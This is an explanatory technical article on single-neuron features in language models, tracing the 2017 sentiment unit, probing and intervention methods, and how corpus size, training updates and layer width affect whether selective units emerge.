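# Interpretable single-neuron features in language models and their dependence on scale

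## What a single-neuron feature is and what scale means

A language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Engineers train it on large amounts of unannotated text. The trained network turns each stretch of input into a long list of numbers, most of which mean nothing to a human reader. Occasionally one of these numbers tracks something a person can name, such as the language of a passage, and researchers call this a single-neuron feature. *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) reports the best-known example, a unit that separates positive from negative reviews in a network trained only to predict text. How far such units depend on the size of the network and the amount of training text is an empirical question, but it is awkward to state because "neuron" refers to different quantities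 in different architectures and "scale" can refer to at least five quantities.

### Predicting the next byte or token

A model receives text as a sequence of tokens $x_1,\dots,x_n$. A token may be a word, a fragment of a word or a single byte, the eight-bit number in which computers store a letter of plain English. The model breaks the probability of the whole sequence into a chain of guesses about the next token:

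$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average of $-\log P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$, the cross-entropy loss. With bytes as tokens and logarithms to base 2, this loss is measured in bits per byte. A model that gave all 256 byte values equal probability would have a loss of 8; the network of Radford and colleagues reached 1.12. João Carvalho, who repeated their work in a master's project at the University of Freiburg, notes that using bytes limits the alphabet to 256 symbols and lets the same model read any language.

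This objective has no term for sentiment or grammar. If a unit comes to track sentiment, the most likely reason is that sentiment helps predict the rest of a review, though Radford and colleagues offer this only as a possibility.

### Units in an LSTM and in a transformer

The early studies used recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and carry a state forward. In the LSTM (long short-term memory network) that state has two parts, a hidden state $h_t$ and a cell state $c_t$, each a vector of $D$ numbers. In the form that Carvalho gives, without bias terms, the network updates them as follows:

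$$f_t=\sigma(W_f[h_{t-1},x_t]),\quad i_t=\sigma(W_i[h_{t-1},x_t]),\quad o_t=\sigma(W_o[h_{t-1},x_t])$$

$$c_t=f_t\odot c_{t-1}+i_t\odot\tanh(W_c[h_{t-1},x_t]),\qquad h_t=o_t\odot\tanh(c_t)$$

Here $\sigma$ maps every entry to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The vectors $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ are gates. When an entry of the forget gate $f_t$ is near 1 and the same entry of the input gate $i_t$ is near 0, the matching entry of $c_t$ keeps its old value, so a single number can persist across many bytes. The output gate $o_t$ controls how much of each entry passes into $h_t$, from which the network computes its prediction. From here on, a unit of an LSTM means one entry of the cell state $c_t$. Radford and colleagues used a variant, the multiplicative LSTM, with 4,096 units.

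Current language models are transformers. A transformer has no state that it updates token by token. It passes a vector for each token through a stack of layers, in which attention moves information between positions and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then works on each position separately. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, write the first half of the MLP in layer $\ell$ as

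$$m_t^{(\ell)}=\phi\left(W_{\text{in}}^{(\ell)}h_t^{(\ell)}+b_{\text{in}}^{(\ell)}\right)$$

where $h_t^{(\ell)}$ is now the vector for token $t$ as it enters the MLP and $\phi$ is a nonlinear function that acts on each entry by itself. A unit of a transformer is one entry of $m_t^{(\ell)}$. A second matrix then projects the units back into the residual stream, the running sum through which the layers communicate.

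The axes of the residual stream are arbitrary, because one could rotate its coordinates, undo the rotation in the neighbouring weights, and have a model that behaves as before. The same can't be done with the MLP units, because $\phi$ acts on each entry separately and a rotation would change its result. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, call a set of axes fixed in this way a privileged basis and argue that its individual coordinates are more likely to mean something on their own. Radford and colleagues make a similar suggestion about the entry-by-entry gates of the LSTM. Both arguments are about what training favours, so they don't guarantee that any given unit has a meaning.

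### Features, selectivity and superposition

A feature is a property of the text that the model represents, such as sentiment, grammatical number or programming language. There is no agreed definition, and Gurnee and colleagues settle for a property of the input that most people would recognise. A selective unit's activation (its value on a given input) follows one feature and little else. A monosemantic unit responds to exactly one feature, and a polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated ones. In superposition, a model represents more features than it has units, so features have to share units.

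Whether a unit is monosemantic or polysemantic depends on how finely one divides the features. Dravid and colleagues describe a unit that responds to cats and dogs. It is monosemantic if the feature is "mammal" and polysemantic if the features are species. They distinguish both terms from superposition, which concerns interference between features in the network's activations and does not depend on what a human would count as one concept. Selectivity is easier to measure than these other properties because it comes in degrees.

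### How researchers find a selective unit

The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's units as input and predicts a feature. The model itself stays fixed throughout. For a feature with two values, such as positive and negative sentiment, the method runs like this:

1. Run labelled texts through the trained model and record the units. Radford and colleagues started each text from a state of zeros, took the cell state after the last byte, and applied tanh to bring every value between −1 and 1. In a transformer, researchers often average each unit over the tokens of a passage.
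2. Fit a logistic regression on all $D$ units at once. It predicts $\hat y=\sigma(w\cdot u+b)$ from the vector of units $u$, and its weights minimise the classification loss plus a penalty $\lambda\sum_i|w_i|$. This is the L1 penalty, and it drives most of the weights to zero.
3. Find the weight with the largest absolute value. In Carvalho's replication, one of 2,048 weights stood well clear of the rest, at unit 981.
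4. Refit the classifier on that unit alone, which amounts to choosing a threshold, and score it on texts that the fit did not use.
5. Plot a histogram of the unit's values, coloured by label. A good sentiment unit shows two humps with little overlap. The sign is arbitrary: negative values of unit 981 went with positive reviews.

The third step can mislead. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, compared ways of ranking units and found that, for small sets, even a linear probe scored better on units chosen by another method than on the units to which it gave the largest weights. When looking for a single unit, one can easily avoid this problem by testing every unit, since fitting 4,096 one-variable classifiers takes little compute. A penalised regression can also miss a unit that duplicates another. If two units carry nearly the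 same sentiment signal, one may get a large weight and the other a weight close to zero, so someone reading the weights would count one sentiment unit instead of two.

Histograms can also mislead. Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron that identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were section headings, which were so rare among the non-title tokens that they were invisible in the normalised plot and appeared only in the raw counts.

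### The single-unit gap

The single-unit gap is the accuracy of a probe on all units minus the accuracy of a probe on the best single unit, in percentage points. On IMDB film reviews, Radford and colleagues obtained 92.88 per cent from all 4,096 units and 92.30 per cent from one, a gap of 0.58 points. On a different set of labelled reviews, Carvalho obtained 84.8 and 80 per cent, a gap of 4.8 points. If the single-unit probe uses the unit with the largest weight and that unit is not the best one, the measured gap overstates the true gap.

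A small gap means that a linear classifier gains little from the other units once it has the first. The other units may still duplicate the first unit's information, or carry more information in a form that a linear probe cannot read, so Radford and colleagues' small gap does not justify their suggestion that a single number holds almost all the information on sentiment that their model retains. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) treats the presence of information and its linear decodability as separate questions for this reason. A large gap can mean that the feature lies in superposition across many polysemantic units, or that it is a compound of simpler features, each with its own clean unit. In an example from Gurnee and colleagues, separate units for *living*, *female* and *plays soccer* would give a poor one-unit probe and a good three-unit probe for "living female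 soccer player" without any superposition. The gap means little without the probes' accuracies, because two probes that both perform at chance also have a gap of zero.

High single-unit accuracy also leaves open whether the model uses the unit. The probe is an addition by the researcher, and its accuracy measures what the researcher can read off. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, activations can contain leftovers of earlier processing that no later computation touches. (A different worry is that a probe may score well by memorising which words go with which label, which is why researchers compare it with a control probe trained on random labels, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) recounts. A probe with one weight and one threshold has hardly any room to memorise.)

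To learn whether a model uses a unit, one has to change the unit and see what happens to the output, because the units most useful to a probe may not be those that most affect the model's predictions. Antverg and Belinkov compared three ways of ranking the 768 coordinates of the word vectors in multilingual BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words. The ranking that picked the best small sets for a probe did poorly when the researchers altered the chosen coordinates and watched the model's predictions. A plain ranking by difference in class means did best in that test, though it was usually the weakest of the three for probing. These are residual-stream coordinates, so the result carries over to MLP units only by analogy. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar gap in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google model with nine billion parameters. The study took a probe for true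 and false statements and broke it down into features, each a combination of many units. The features that weighed most in the probe overlapped by only about 12 per cent with those to which the model's behaviour was most sensitive. Deleting features from the overlap flipped the model's answer in up to 27 per cent of cases, against 6 per cent for features that mattered only to the probe and 1 per cent for random ones.

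### What "scale" can mean

A claim that selective units appear "with scale" may refer to the training corpus, the number of updates, the hidden-layer width, the total number of parameters or the sequence length. The original sentiment run and the Freiburg replication differ in all of these:

| Quantity | Original run (2017) | Freiburg replication |
|---|---|---|
| Training corpus | about 82 million Amazon reviews, 38 billion bytes | about 65 million reviews from the same collection |
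| Weight updates | 1 million | about 1.9 million |
| Hidden-layer width | 4,096 units | 2,048 units |
| Total parameters | about 80 million | about 19 million (computed from the equations above) |
| Sequence length | 256 bytes | 128 bytes |

The training corpus is the unlabelled text, and an update is one adjustment of the weights. Each update in both runs used 128 subsequences, but the replication halved the sequence length and so used half as much text per update. It therefore made nearly twice as many updates on somewhat less text. The number of updates can also grow without new text if training repeats the corpus.

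Parameter count also grows at a different rate from width. Each of the four matrices in the LSTM equations has $D$ rows and $D+256$ columns when the input is a byte, which makes $4D(D+256)$ weights, so halving the width removes almost three quarters of them. In a transformer, the total number of units is the MLP width times the number of layers, so a deeper model has more units at the same width. Gurnee and colleagues studied Pythia, a family of open models in several sizes. Between the models with 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, the parameter count grows about a hundredfold, while the number of units grows about 44-fold, from roughly 12,000 to 524,000. Dravid and colleagues note that all the Pythia models had the same mixture of data and the same number of training tokens, so a comparison within the family varies model size while holding the corpus fixed.

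Sequence length is the number of bytes or tokens in one training subsequence. In a recurrent network, it limits how far back the gradient (the set of derivatives used to update the weights) can reach. Both sentiment runs carried the network's state from one subsequence to the next, so information could travel further than the 128 or 256 bytes that limited the gradient.

Published runs are hard to compare because they differ in several ways at once. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of labelled sentences from film reviews, the replication's probe reached 84.8 per cent, compared with 91.8 per cent for the original. The replication had a narrower layer, shorter sequences, less text and an ordinary LSTM instead of a multiplicative one, and the two scores alone are not enough to tell which of these differences caused the seven-point gap.

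The number of labelled examples is separate from all five quantities. These examples are the annotated texts on which the researcher fits the probe after the language model has finished training, so adding more of them does not change the model. There are also far fewer of them, with 6,920 labelled sentences for fitting in the Treebank and 82 million reviews in the corpus. The two are easy to confuse because machine-learning papers call both "training data". Radford and colleagues, for example, report that accuracy on Yelp reviews rose by little more than one per cent over a ten-thousand-fold increase in "training data". The set of labelled Yelp reviews grew while the language model and its Amazon corpus stayed the same, so the plateau is no evidence about what a larger corpus would do. The number of labelled examples does affect the single-unit gap, however. A probe with 4,096 weights and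 a few dozen labelled texts will fit accidents of the sample, which a one-unit probe can hardly do, so the gap may look small or even negative when labels are scarce.

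## The first report of a sentiment unit

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, all then at the AI company OpenAI, wanted a network that could learn, without labels, to represent sentences well enough for other tasks; they were not looking for a single-neuron feature. An earlier method, skip-thought vectors, had learned from a corpus of books and did worse than supervised classifiers, even on tasks with only a few thousand labelled examples. Radford and colleagues suspected that this was because books contain little text that resembles product reviews and because the networks of the time were too small. So they chose sentiment analysis as their task and trained a large network on a very large corpus of text similar to the task's.

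### The network and the training run

The corpus contains 82 million Amazon reviews from May 1996 to July 2014. The researchers divided it into 1,000 shards and set aside one for validation and one for testing. They trained the network to predict bytes partly for simplicity and partly to test whether such a low-level objective would produce anything as abstract as sentiment.

The network had a single layer. Its design, the multiplicative LSTM, comes from *Optimizing and Contrasting Recurrent Neural Network Architectures* (2015), where the motive was to combine two strengths. An LSTM can store information undisturbed for a long time, while a multiplicative recurrent network can change how one state leads to the next depending on the input. The hybrid first computes an intermediate state, here called $z_t$, and then feeds it to the gates in place of the previous hidden state. With the symbols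 adapted from *A Survey of Recursive and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025), the intermediate state and the forget gate are

$$z_t=(W_{zx}x_t)\odot(W_{zh}h_{t-1}),\qquad f_t=\sigma(W_{fx}x_t+W_{fz}z_t)$$

and the other gates have the same form. In an ordinary LSTM the current byte adds something to the input of each gate. Here it also rescales the contribution of the past, entry by entry, so the same history can have a different effect after a different byte. The cell state works as before.

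Radford and colleagues found that the multiplicative LSTM learned faster than an ordinary LSTM of the same width and reached a lower loss within their time budget. Part of that advantage may come from size, since the extra matrix in $z_t$ gives the multiplicative network about a quarter more weights.

Training consisted of one pass over the corpus and used Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent, with a step size that fell linearly from 0.0005 to zero. The run took about a month on four graphics processors. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the blog post that accompanied the paper, gives the speed as 12,500 characters per second. A million updates, each on 128 subsequences of 256 bytes, cover 32.8 billion bytes, which would take about 30 days at that speed, roughly in line with the reported month.

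The training run was large for its time, though the network had only about as many parameters as the smallest Pythia model. Training soon became faster. In *Large Scale Language Modeling*, Puri, Kirby and colleagues (2018) used 128 newer processors to train a network of the same size and design for three passes over the Amazon reviews in four hours.

### How the unit came to light

The researchers kept the network fixed and fitted logistic regressions to its final cell state, using the procedure described in the previous section. The byte-level network was trained on reviews separated by newlines, so the researchers replaced every newline inside a test text with a space to keep the network from treating the newline as the start of a new review.

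On the binary version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the probe scored 91.8 per cent, beating the previous best of 90.2, set by an ensemble of 30 models. According to OpenAI, the probe needed only 11 labelled sentences to match one well-known supervised network and 232 to match the ensemble, while both of those systems had used the full training set. On the fine-grained version, which asks for the degree of sentiment, the probe scored 52.9 per cent, below the record of 53.6, a result that Radford and colleagues found confusing.

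The small number of labels the probe needed suggested that it relied on few units, since an L1 penalty helps most when most inputs are irrelevant. The researchers noticed that the penalised probe used surprisingly few units, and when they looked at the weights on several datasets, one unit stood out. If a single unit carries most of the signal, the probe only has to find that unit and set a threshold, and a dozen examples can be enough for that.

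They then tested the unit alone on IMDB. It reached 92.30 per cent accuracy, beating a strong supervised baseline built on three-word sequences (91.87 per cent), though a semi-supervised method had reached 94.09 per cent. On the 25,000 test reviews, the single unit made 1,925 errors and the probe on all units made 1,780, a difference of 145 reviews, or 0.58 percentage points.

The histogram of the unit's final values on IMDB has two clearly separated humps, one for each label. Some of that separation comes from the choice of reviews. According to the README for Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset*, the labelled sets include only negative reviews with scores of at most 4 out of 10 and positive reviews with scores of at least 7. A histogram over all reviews would probably have more values in the middle, even if the unit tracked sentiment perfectly.

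The claim that one unit holds nearly all of the network's information on sentiment rests on IMDB, the most favourable of the four datasets tested by Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*. They measured the single-unit gap using the published weights of the 2017 network and their own division into training and test texts. The gap was 0.8 points on IMDB and between 3.0 and 3.3 points on the Treebank and two other collections of short texts. Length may explain the difference, because a long review repeats its verdict many times and so gives the unit more chances to classify it correctly than a single sentence does.

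Radford and colleagues also plotted the unit's value character by character for six reviews, drawn at random from 100 that they had selected for high contrast. The value rises and falls within a review, so it works as a running estimate of local sentiment. OpenAI point out that words such as "best" and "horrendous" cause large shifts. The ends of sentences do too. In "And about 99.8 percent of that got lost in the film", the value drops after "lost" and drops further when the sentence is complete, although "in the film" has no sentiment of its own. A unit that detected only emotional words probably wouldn't drop the second time.

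### Generating reviews with the unit fixed

A language model can also write text by sampling a byte from its predicted distribution, taking that byte as its next input and repeating. Radford and colleagues had the network write reviews this way while they held the sentiment unit at +1 or −1 at every step and let the other units run as usual. This was an early intervention on a single unit of a language model.

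The researchers printed five random samples for each setting. With the unit at +1, the reviews are favourable, and one includes the phrase "Best hammock ever!" With the unit at −1, they contain complaints such as "A waste of time and money", but three of the five open with praise. One begins "Great little item." and then complains that the product is hard to attach to a crib. The researchers report that all the negative samples they drew contained negative sentences and that some also contained positive ones. They suggest that this may be due to the corpus, which has more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

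That explanation is plausible but incomplete. The unit stayed at −1 throughout each review, so something else in the network must have made the opening praise likely. Other units may also represent sentiment, and Donnelly and Roegiest later found that a classifier does almost as well without the sentiment unit. Fixed values of ±1 are also unusual for the network, because the caption to the samples refers to the hidden state, and an entry of $h_t$ gets close to 1 or −1 only when its output gate is almost fully open and its cell value is large.

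The evidence is also informal. Radford and colleagues did not have people or a classifier rate the samples, and they did not hold a different unit at a fixed value for comparison. The samples are strong evidence that the unit influences the tone of the text, but they don't measure how much.

### Why reviews favour this feature

Radford and colleagues call it an open question why their network represented sentiment so cleanly. One can see how sentiment might help with prediction, as they suggest, by treating it as a hidden variable $s$, positive or negative, and writing the prediction of the next byte as

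$$P(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\sum_{s}P(s\mid x_{<t})\,P(x_t\mid x_{<t},s)$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the text so far. After "The strap broke and the seller was", the next word depends heavily on the mood of the writer. A network that keeps track of $P(s\mid x_{<t})$ can therefore make a better guess. For a variable with two values, one number is enough to do this, namely the logarithm of the odds. By Bayes' rule each new byte changes it by an addition:

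$$L_t=L_{t-1}+\log\frac{P(x_t\mid x_{<t},\text{positive})}{P(x_t\mid x_{<t},\text{negative})}$$

An LSTM cell can compute running sums of this kind when its forget gate is near 1. This account is an idealisation, since real reviews are often mixed and the 2017 experiments didn't test whether the unit follows the log odds. But it shows why a single cell would be better suited to representing sentiment than, say, the subject of a review, which takes many numbers to specify. Sentiment also tends to persist, so an estimate from the first sentence can still be useful hundreds of bytes later.

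More direct evidence that sentiment helps with prediction existed before 2017. In *Generative Concatenative Nets Jointly Learn to Write and Classify Reviews*, Lipton, Vikram and McAuley (2015) trained a character-level LSTM on beer reviews, then gave it the reviewer's star rating as an extra input at every character. The rating reduced the median perplexity over test reviews from 2.22 to 2.07. Perplexity here is 2 raised to the loss in bits, so the loss fell by about 0.1 bits per character. The mean perplexity fell much further, from 4.23 to 2.94, but a few very badly predicted reviews can dominate a mean. The 0.1-bit reduction is a generous estimate of how much a sentiment unit could help, because this network had the rating from the first character, while an ordinary language model must infer it from the text.

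Lipton and colleagues also ran their network in reverse to find, character by character, which rating made the text most probable. That rating was negative by the "f" of "awful". The resulting curves resemble the traces of the sentiment unit, although the researchers had supplied the concept of a rating, while the 2017 network learned sentiment from the text alone.

Usefulness can't be the whole explanation. In the same beer-review experiments, the reviewer's identity lowered median perplexity to 2.03, slightly further than the rating did, but nobody would expect a single unit to encode the habits of nearly a thousand reviewers. Usefulness also doesn't explain why the network stored sentiment in one unit instead of spreading it over hundreds. The LSTM's entry-by-entry gates may account for that. Radford and colleagues regard their unit as a scaled-up version of the cells for quotations and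 line position that Karpathy and colleagues reported in 2015.

### What the match between corpus and test contributes

Results were best on tests that resemble the corpus. The table shows the percentage correct for the probe on all units, the better version of skip-thought vectors, and the best supervised result that the paper lists.

| Dataset | Task | All 4,096 units | Skip-thought vectors | Best supervised |
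|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | sentiment of film-review sentences | 86.9 | 79.5 | 83.1 |
| CR | sentiment of product-review sentences | 91.4 | 83.1 | 86.3 |
| SUBJ | subjective or objective sentence | 94.6 | 93.7 | 95.5 |
| MPQA | polarity of opinions | 88.5 | 89.3 | 93.3 |

The network led by a wide margin on the two sets of reviews but had no clear advantage over skip-thought vectors on the other two sets. The MPQA result is the most informative, because the task is close to sentiment analysis but the texts are not reviews. The network did worst on a test of whether two sentences from image and video descriptions are related in meaning. Its scores had a correlation of 0.79 with human judgements, against 0.86 for skip-thought vectors. These results are for the full set of units, so they are only indirect evidence about the sentiment unit, but they suggest that the network learned the sentiment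 of reviews more than sentiment in general.

A further problem with CR is that its sentences come from Amazon reviews, and Radford and colleagues say that it almost certainly overlaps with their training corpus. The network was never given the labels, but it may have been trained to predict the same sentences they later tested it on. IMDB and the Treebank are a fairer test because they consist of film reviews from other sites.

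### The claim about scale

According to the abstract of the 2017 paper, features like this one appear given "sufficient amounts of capacity, training data, and compute time". OpenAI went further and called the phenomenon "a general property of certain large neural networks" that learn to predict the next step of their input. Both claims include size as a condition, but the experiments did not vary size in a way that could test them.

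Radford and colleagues trained smaller networks to choose an architecture, and compared them by how well they predicted text after a single pass through the data. They don't report whether any of these networks had a sentiment unit, or how well each network's best unit separated positive from negative reviews. They also give no such figure for a smaller corpus or for earlier points in the month of training. A network with 500 units might have had a slightly worse sentiment unit or none at all, and the large network might have acquired its unit in the first week. The plateau on Yelp reviews, which they call a "capacity ceiling", doesn't show how the unit depends on scale, because only the number of labelled examples changed.

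The comparison with skip-thought vectors can't isolate the effect of capacity. The researchers had suspected two problems, the wrong kind of text and too little capacity, but their experiment changed both at once, along with the architecture and the training objective. The uneven results in the table fit the first suspicion well but provide little evidence about the second.

The word "sufficient" also makes the claim hard to test, because one can always say that a network without a sentiment unit was too small or trained too briefly. The claim can be tested only with a series of networks that differ in one quantity at a time, each scored by its best single unit.

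Later work established that the unit was not an accident of one training run. Donnelly and Roegiest retrained the model and again found one strongly predictive unit, as had a team at NVIDIA. In both cases, high values indicated negative reviews, the reverse of the original unit. Because both were attempts to reproduce the original network, they don't show how small a network or corpus could be and still produce such a unit.

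## Training runs that vary corpus size and hidden-layer width

In a bachelor's thesis at the University of Freiburg, *Finding Semantic Units in Deep Language Models*, Denk (2018) trained networks that differed in corpus size, width and sequence length. Larger corpora and wider layers both gave better results on sentiment. But each network read its corpus only once, so networks with more text also trained for longer. Experiments at NVIDIA suggest that training time could account for much of the difference.

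### Networks trained on 0.2, 2 and 20 million reviews

Denk trained ordinary LSTMs with 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 units to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. The training sets contained 0.2, 2 or 20 million reviews, and the sequence lengths included 100 and 200 characters. After one pass over the text, Denk fitted a probe on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, took the unit with the largest weight as the candidate sentiment unit and scored it alone.

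No sentiment unit developed with 0.2 million reviews. Results improved with more text and with each increase in width, from 1,024 units to 2,048 and then to 4,096. Sequence length had little effect. The best accuracy using all units was about 87 per cent, roughly five points below the 2017 network's.

This procedure produces a candidate in every network, because some weight is always the largest. In a network with 2,048 units trained on 20 million reviews, the candidate was unit 2034, which Denk presents as a real sentiment unit. In a network with 1,024 units trained on 0.2 million reviews, it was unit 132, but Denk concluded that no sentiment unit had developed at that corpus size. Deciding that a sentiment unit is absent therefore means judging how well the candidate separates the two classes, and a moderately accurate unit could count as absent in one study and weak in another. The procedure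 could also miss a weak sentiment unit, though probably not a strong one.

The negative result at 0.2 million reviews is still fairly solid because it comes from more than one network. If Denk trained every width with both sequence lengths, six networks failed to develop the unit. If each had an even chance of developing it, the probability of all six failing would be 1 in 64.

Denk identifies only the smallest corpus as failing to produce a sentiment unit, so in these networks the unit seems to emerge somewhere between 0.2 and 2 million reviews. Three corpora, each ten times the size of the last, can't show whether the unit appears suddenly in that range or improves gradually.

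### In a single pass, more text means more updates

The number of weight updates follows from the other settings. If a corpus has $N$ reviews of $b$ bytes on average, training makes $E$ passes over it, and each update uses $B$ subsequences of $T$ bytes, the number of updates is

$$U=\frac{E\,N\,b}{B\,T}$$

Reviews in Radford and colleagues' training run averaged about 463 bytes, and each update used 32,768 bytes. The table applies these figures to Denk's three corpora and to the full collection.

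| Reviews | Bytes | Updates in one pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 million | 93 million | 2,800 |
| 2 million | 930 million | 28,000 |
| 20 million | 9.3 billion | 283,000 |
| 82 million | 38 billion | 1.16 million |

Radford and colleagues give their own total as 1 million, which is presumably rounded. Denk may have used a different batch size from theirs, which would change the numbers in the last column but not their proportions.

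In a single pass, corpus size and training time are nearly the same variable. Every review is new to the network, so a run on 0.2 million reviews is much like the first hundredth of a run on 20 million. The main difference would be the learning rate (the step size of the updates) if it falls to zero by the end of each run, as it did in 2017. A run that stops after 2,800 updates doesn't show what the network would learn from the same 0.2 million reviews in 280,000 updates. The network also can't have failed by memorising its corpus, because it never saw any review twice.

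The formula also affects the comparison of sequence lengths. With the same corpus and the same number of subsequences per update, a network trained on 100-character sequences gets twice as many updates as one trained on 200-character sequences. The extra updates could therefore have offset any harm from backpropagating through fewer characters.

Puri and colleagues at NVIDIA changed the number of updates while keeping the text the same. They wanted to train the 2017 network on many processors at once, which required very large batches. One pass over the Amazon reviews takes 72,600 updates with 2,048 subsequences per update, but only 4,600 with 32,768. They ran one pass at each of five batch sizes and at two initial learning rates, then measured accuracy on the Treebank with a probe on all 4,096 units.

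| Subsequences per update | Updates | Accuracy at rate 0.0005 | Accuracy at rate 0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 72,600 | 89.1 | 89.0 |
| 4,096 | 37,300 | 89.3 | 89.2 |
| 8,192 | 18,600 | 87.3 | 89.5 |
| 16,384 | 9,300 | 85.1 | 89.0 |
| 32,768 | 4,600 | 75.2 | 87.1 |

All ten networks trained on the same 38 billion bytes. At the lower learning rate, cutting the number of updates to 4,600 lowered scores by 14 points on the Treebank and 16 on IMDB. At the higher rate, it lowered them by only about two points on the Treebank and four on IMDB, so the effect of the number of updates depends on their size.

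The initial learning rate and the number of updates can be combined by multiplying them. Adam, the optimiser used here, moves each weight by very roughly the learning rate at every update, so the product is a crude measure of how far the weights can travel. Plotted against this product, the accuracies of the ten runs fall close to a single curve. Accuracy is 75.2 per cent at a product of 2.3, 85.1 at 4.7, about 87 at 9.3 and 13.8, and between 89.0 and 89.5 from 18.7 upwards. The pattern does not hold when the learning rate is too high. At a rate of 0.008 and 72,600 updates, the Treebank score was only 79.4.

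With the 2017 batch size and learning rate, a run on 0.2 million reviews has a product of 1.4. That is below the lowest value in NVIDIA's experiment, where a network that had read all 82 million reviews scored only 75.2 per cent. A run on 2 million reviews has a product of 14, near the top of the curve. So Denk's smallest corpus may have failed because training was too short, and the jump between 0.2 and 2 million reviews is about what one would expect if the variety of the text had no effect. This is only an estimate, because Denk may have used other settings and the NVIDIA networks were multiplicative LSTMs. NVIDIA's scores also come from all units together, so they don't show when a single unit became selective.

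More updates on the same text also helped in a later experiment by Puri and colleagues. With the largest batch, increasing training from one pass to three raised the number of updates from 4,600 to about 14,000 and the Treebank score from 87.1 to 90.1 per cent. The learning rate also fell more slowly in the longer run, which may account for part of the gain. In two other runs, both with 100,000 updates, one network was trained for 1.4 passes through the corpus and the other for 2.7. Both scored 90.6 on the Treebank, but the second scored slightly higher on IMDB, at 92.7 against 92.1.

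None of these experiments trained a network for a long time on a small corpus. One could compare 100 passes over 0.2 million reviews with a single pass over 20 million, since both take about 283,000 updates at the 2017 settings. If a sentiment unit developed in both cases, the amount of distinct text would matter little beyond 0.2 million reviews. If none developed with the repeated corpus, the result would be harder to interpret, because the network could have memorised the text. An LSTM with 4,096 units has about 71 million weights, compared with 93 million bytes in the smaller corpus, whereas one with 1,024 units has about 5 million weights. Radford and colleagues chose a large corpus partly because results on small ones depend mostly on how well one prevents overfitting.

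### Width and parameter count

The effect of width is easier to isolate than the effect of the corpus, because networks of different widths can be trained on the same text for the same number of updates. However, wider networks need more computation. Denk found that doubling the number of units quadrupled training time, so the network with 4,096 units needed about sixteen times as much computation as the one with 1,024. With the same amount of computation, the narrow network could have been trained on about sixteen times as much text, and it is unknown whether it would then have matched the wide one.

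Puri and colleagues trained multiplicative LSTMs with 256, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 units, and the wider ones predicted reviews better. The widest reached a loss of 1.038 bits per character and scored 93.8 per cent on the Treebank, compared with 91.8 for the 2017 network. To fit it into memory, they reduced the batch to 768 subsequences, which gave it about 193,000 updates per pass instead of 72,600. The extra updates are unlikely to explain the gain, because networks with 4,096 units had stopped improving well before 72,600 updates in the experiment with batch sizes. The result is therefore fairly good evidence that width improves the representation as a whole, but weaker evidence about single units, because a probe on 8,192 units has twice as many inputs as one on 4,096 and can improve without any one unit becoming more selective.

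In the episode *Ilya Sutskever* of the Lex Fridman Podcast (2020), Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, recalled that when he and his colleagues enlarged their LSTM from 500 to 4,000 cells, one unit began to represent the sentiment of a review. He called this "very clear evidence" that a small network does not capture sentiment and a large one does. In his account, a language model first learns the patterns that are easiest to exploit, such as spaces, capital letters, spelling and syntax. It starts to learn meaning only when it has nothing left to gain from these patterns, and a small network never reaches that stage.

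Sutskever was in a position to know, and his account fits Denk's results. Denk's observations imply that networks with 1,024 units developed a sentiment unit on the larger corpora. If they did, the unit could well disappear at a width near 500. But Sutskever was speaking from memory about three years later and gave no accuracies. Even if he remembered exactly, his account doesn't show whether the network needed more units or more weights, because going from 500 to 4,000 units also multiplies the number of weights by about 45.

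OpenAI developed a method that could separate these two possibilities. In an ordinary LSTM, every unit feeds into the gates of every other, so widening it adds many weights. OpenAI's *Block-sparse GPU kernels* describes software for matrices in which whole blocks of weights are zero. This software can be used to build a "small-world" LSTM, which keeps a short chain of connections between any two units and can be much wider without having more weights. According to The Register's *OpenAI uses cunning code to speed up GPU machine learning* (2017), OpenAI used sparse networks for sentiment analysis and lowered the best error rate on IMDB from 5.91 to 5.01 per cent. The dense network of 2017 had an error rate of 7.12 per cent using all its units. An error rate for a whole network doesn't show whether its sentiment unit became more accurate, but scoring a series of these sparse networks by their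 best units would separate the effect of width from that of parameter count.

### Spam and song lyrics

Wider layers did not help with every feature. Denk also trained networks for five passes over 23,220 emails, 8,175 of them spam, from a public collection built around the energy company Enron's emails. The probe used 2,100 labelled emails for fitting and 600 for testing, half of them spam. The best single units for detecting spam came from networks with 1,024 units, followed by those with 2,048 and then 4,096. Networks trained on 200-character sequences had better spam units than those trained on 100-character sequences.

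This reversal may have occurred because a wide network needs more text than the emails provided, or because there were too few labelled emails to identify its best spam unit. A probe on 4,096 units has almost twice as many weights as there were emails to fit them on, so its largest weight may belong to a unit that matched the sample by chance. The choice is more reliable with 1,024 units. The wide network may therefore have had a spam unit as good as the narrow network's best, which the procedure missed. Testing every unit separately on the 300 validation emails would show which explanation is right. Denk also calls the results for single spam units "very lopsided", which is a reason not to rely much on their order.

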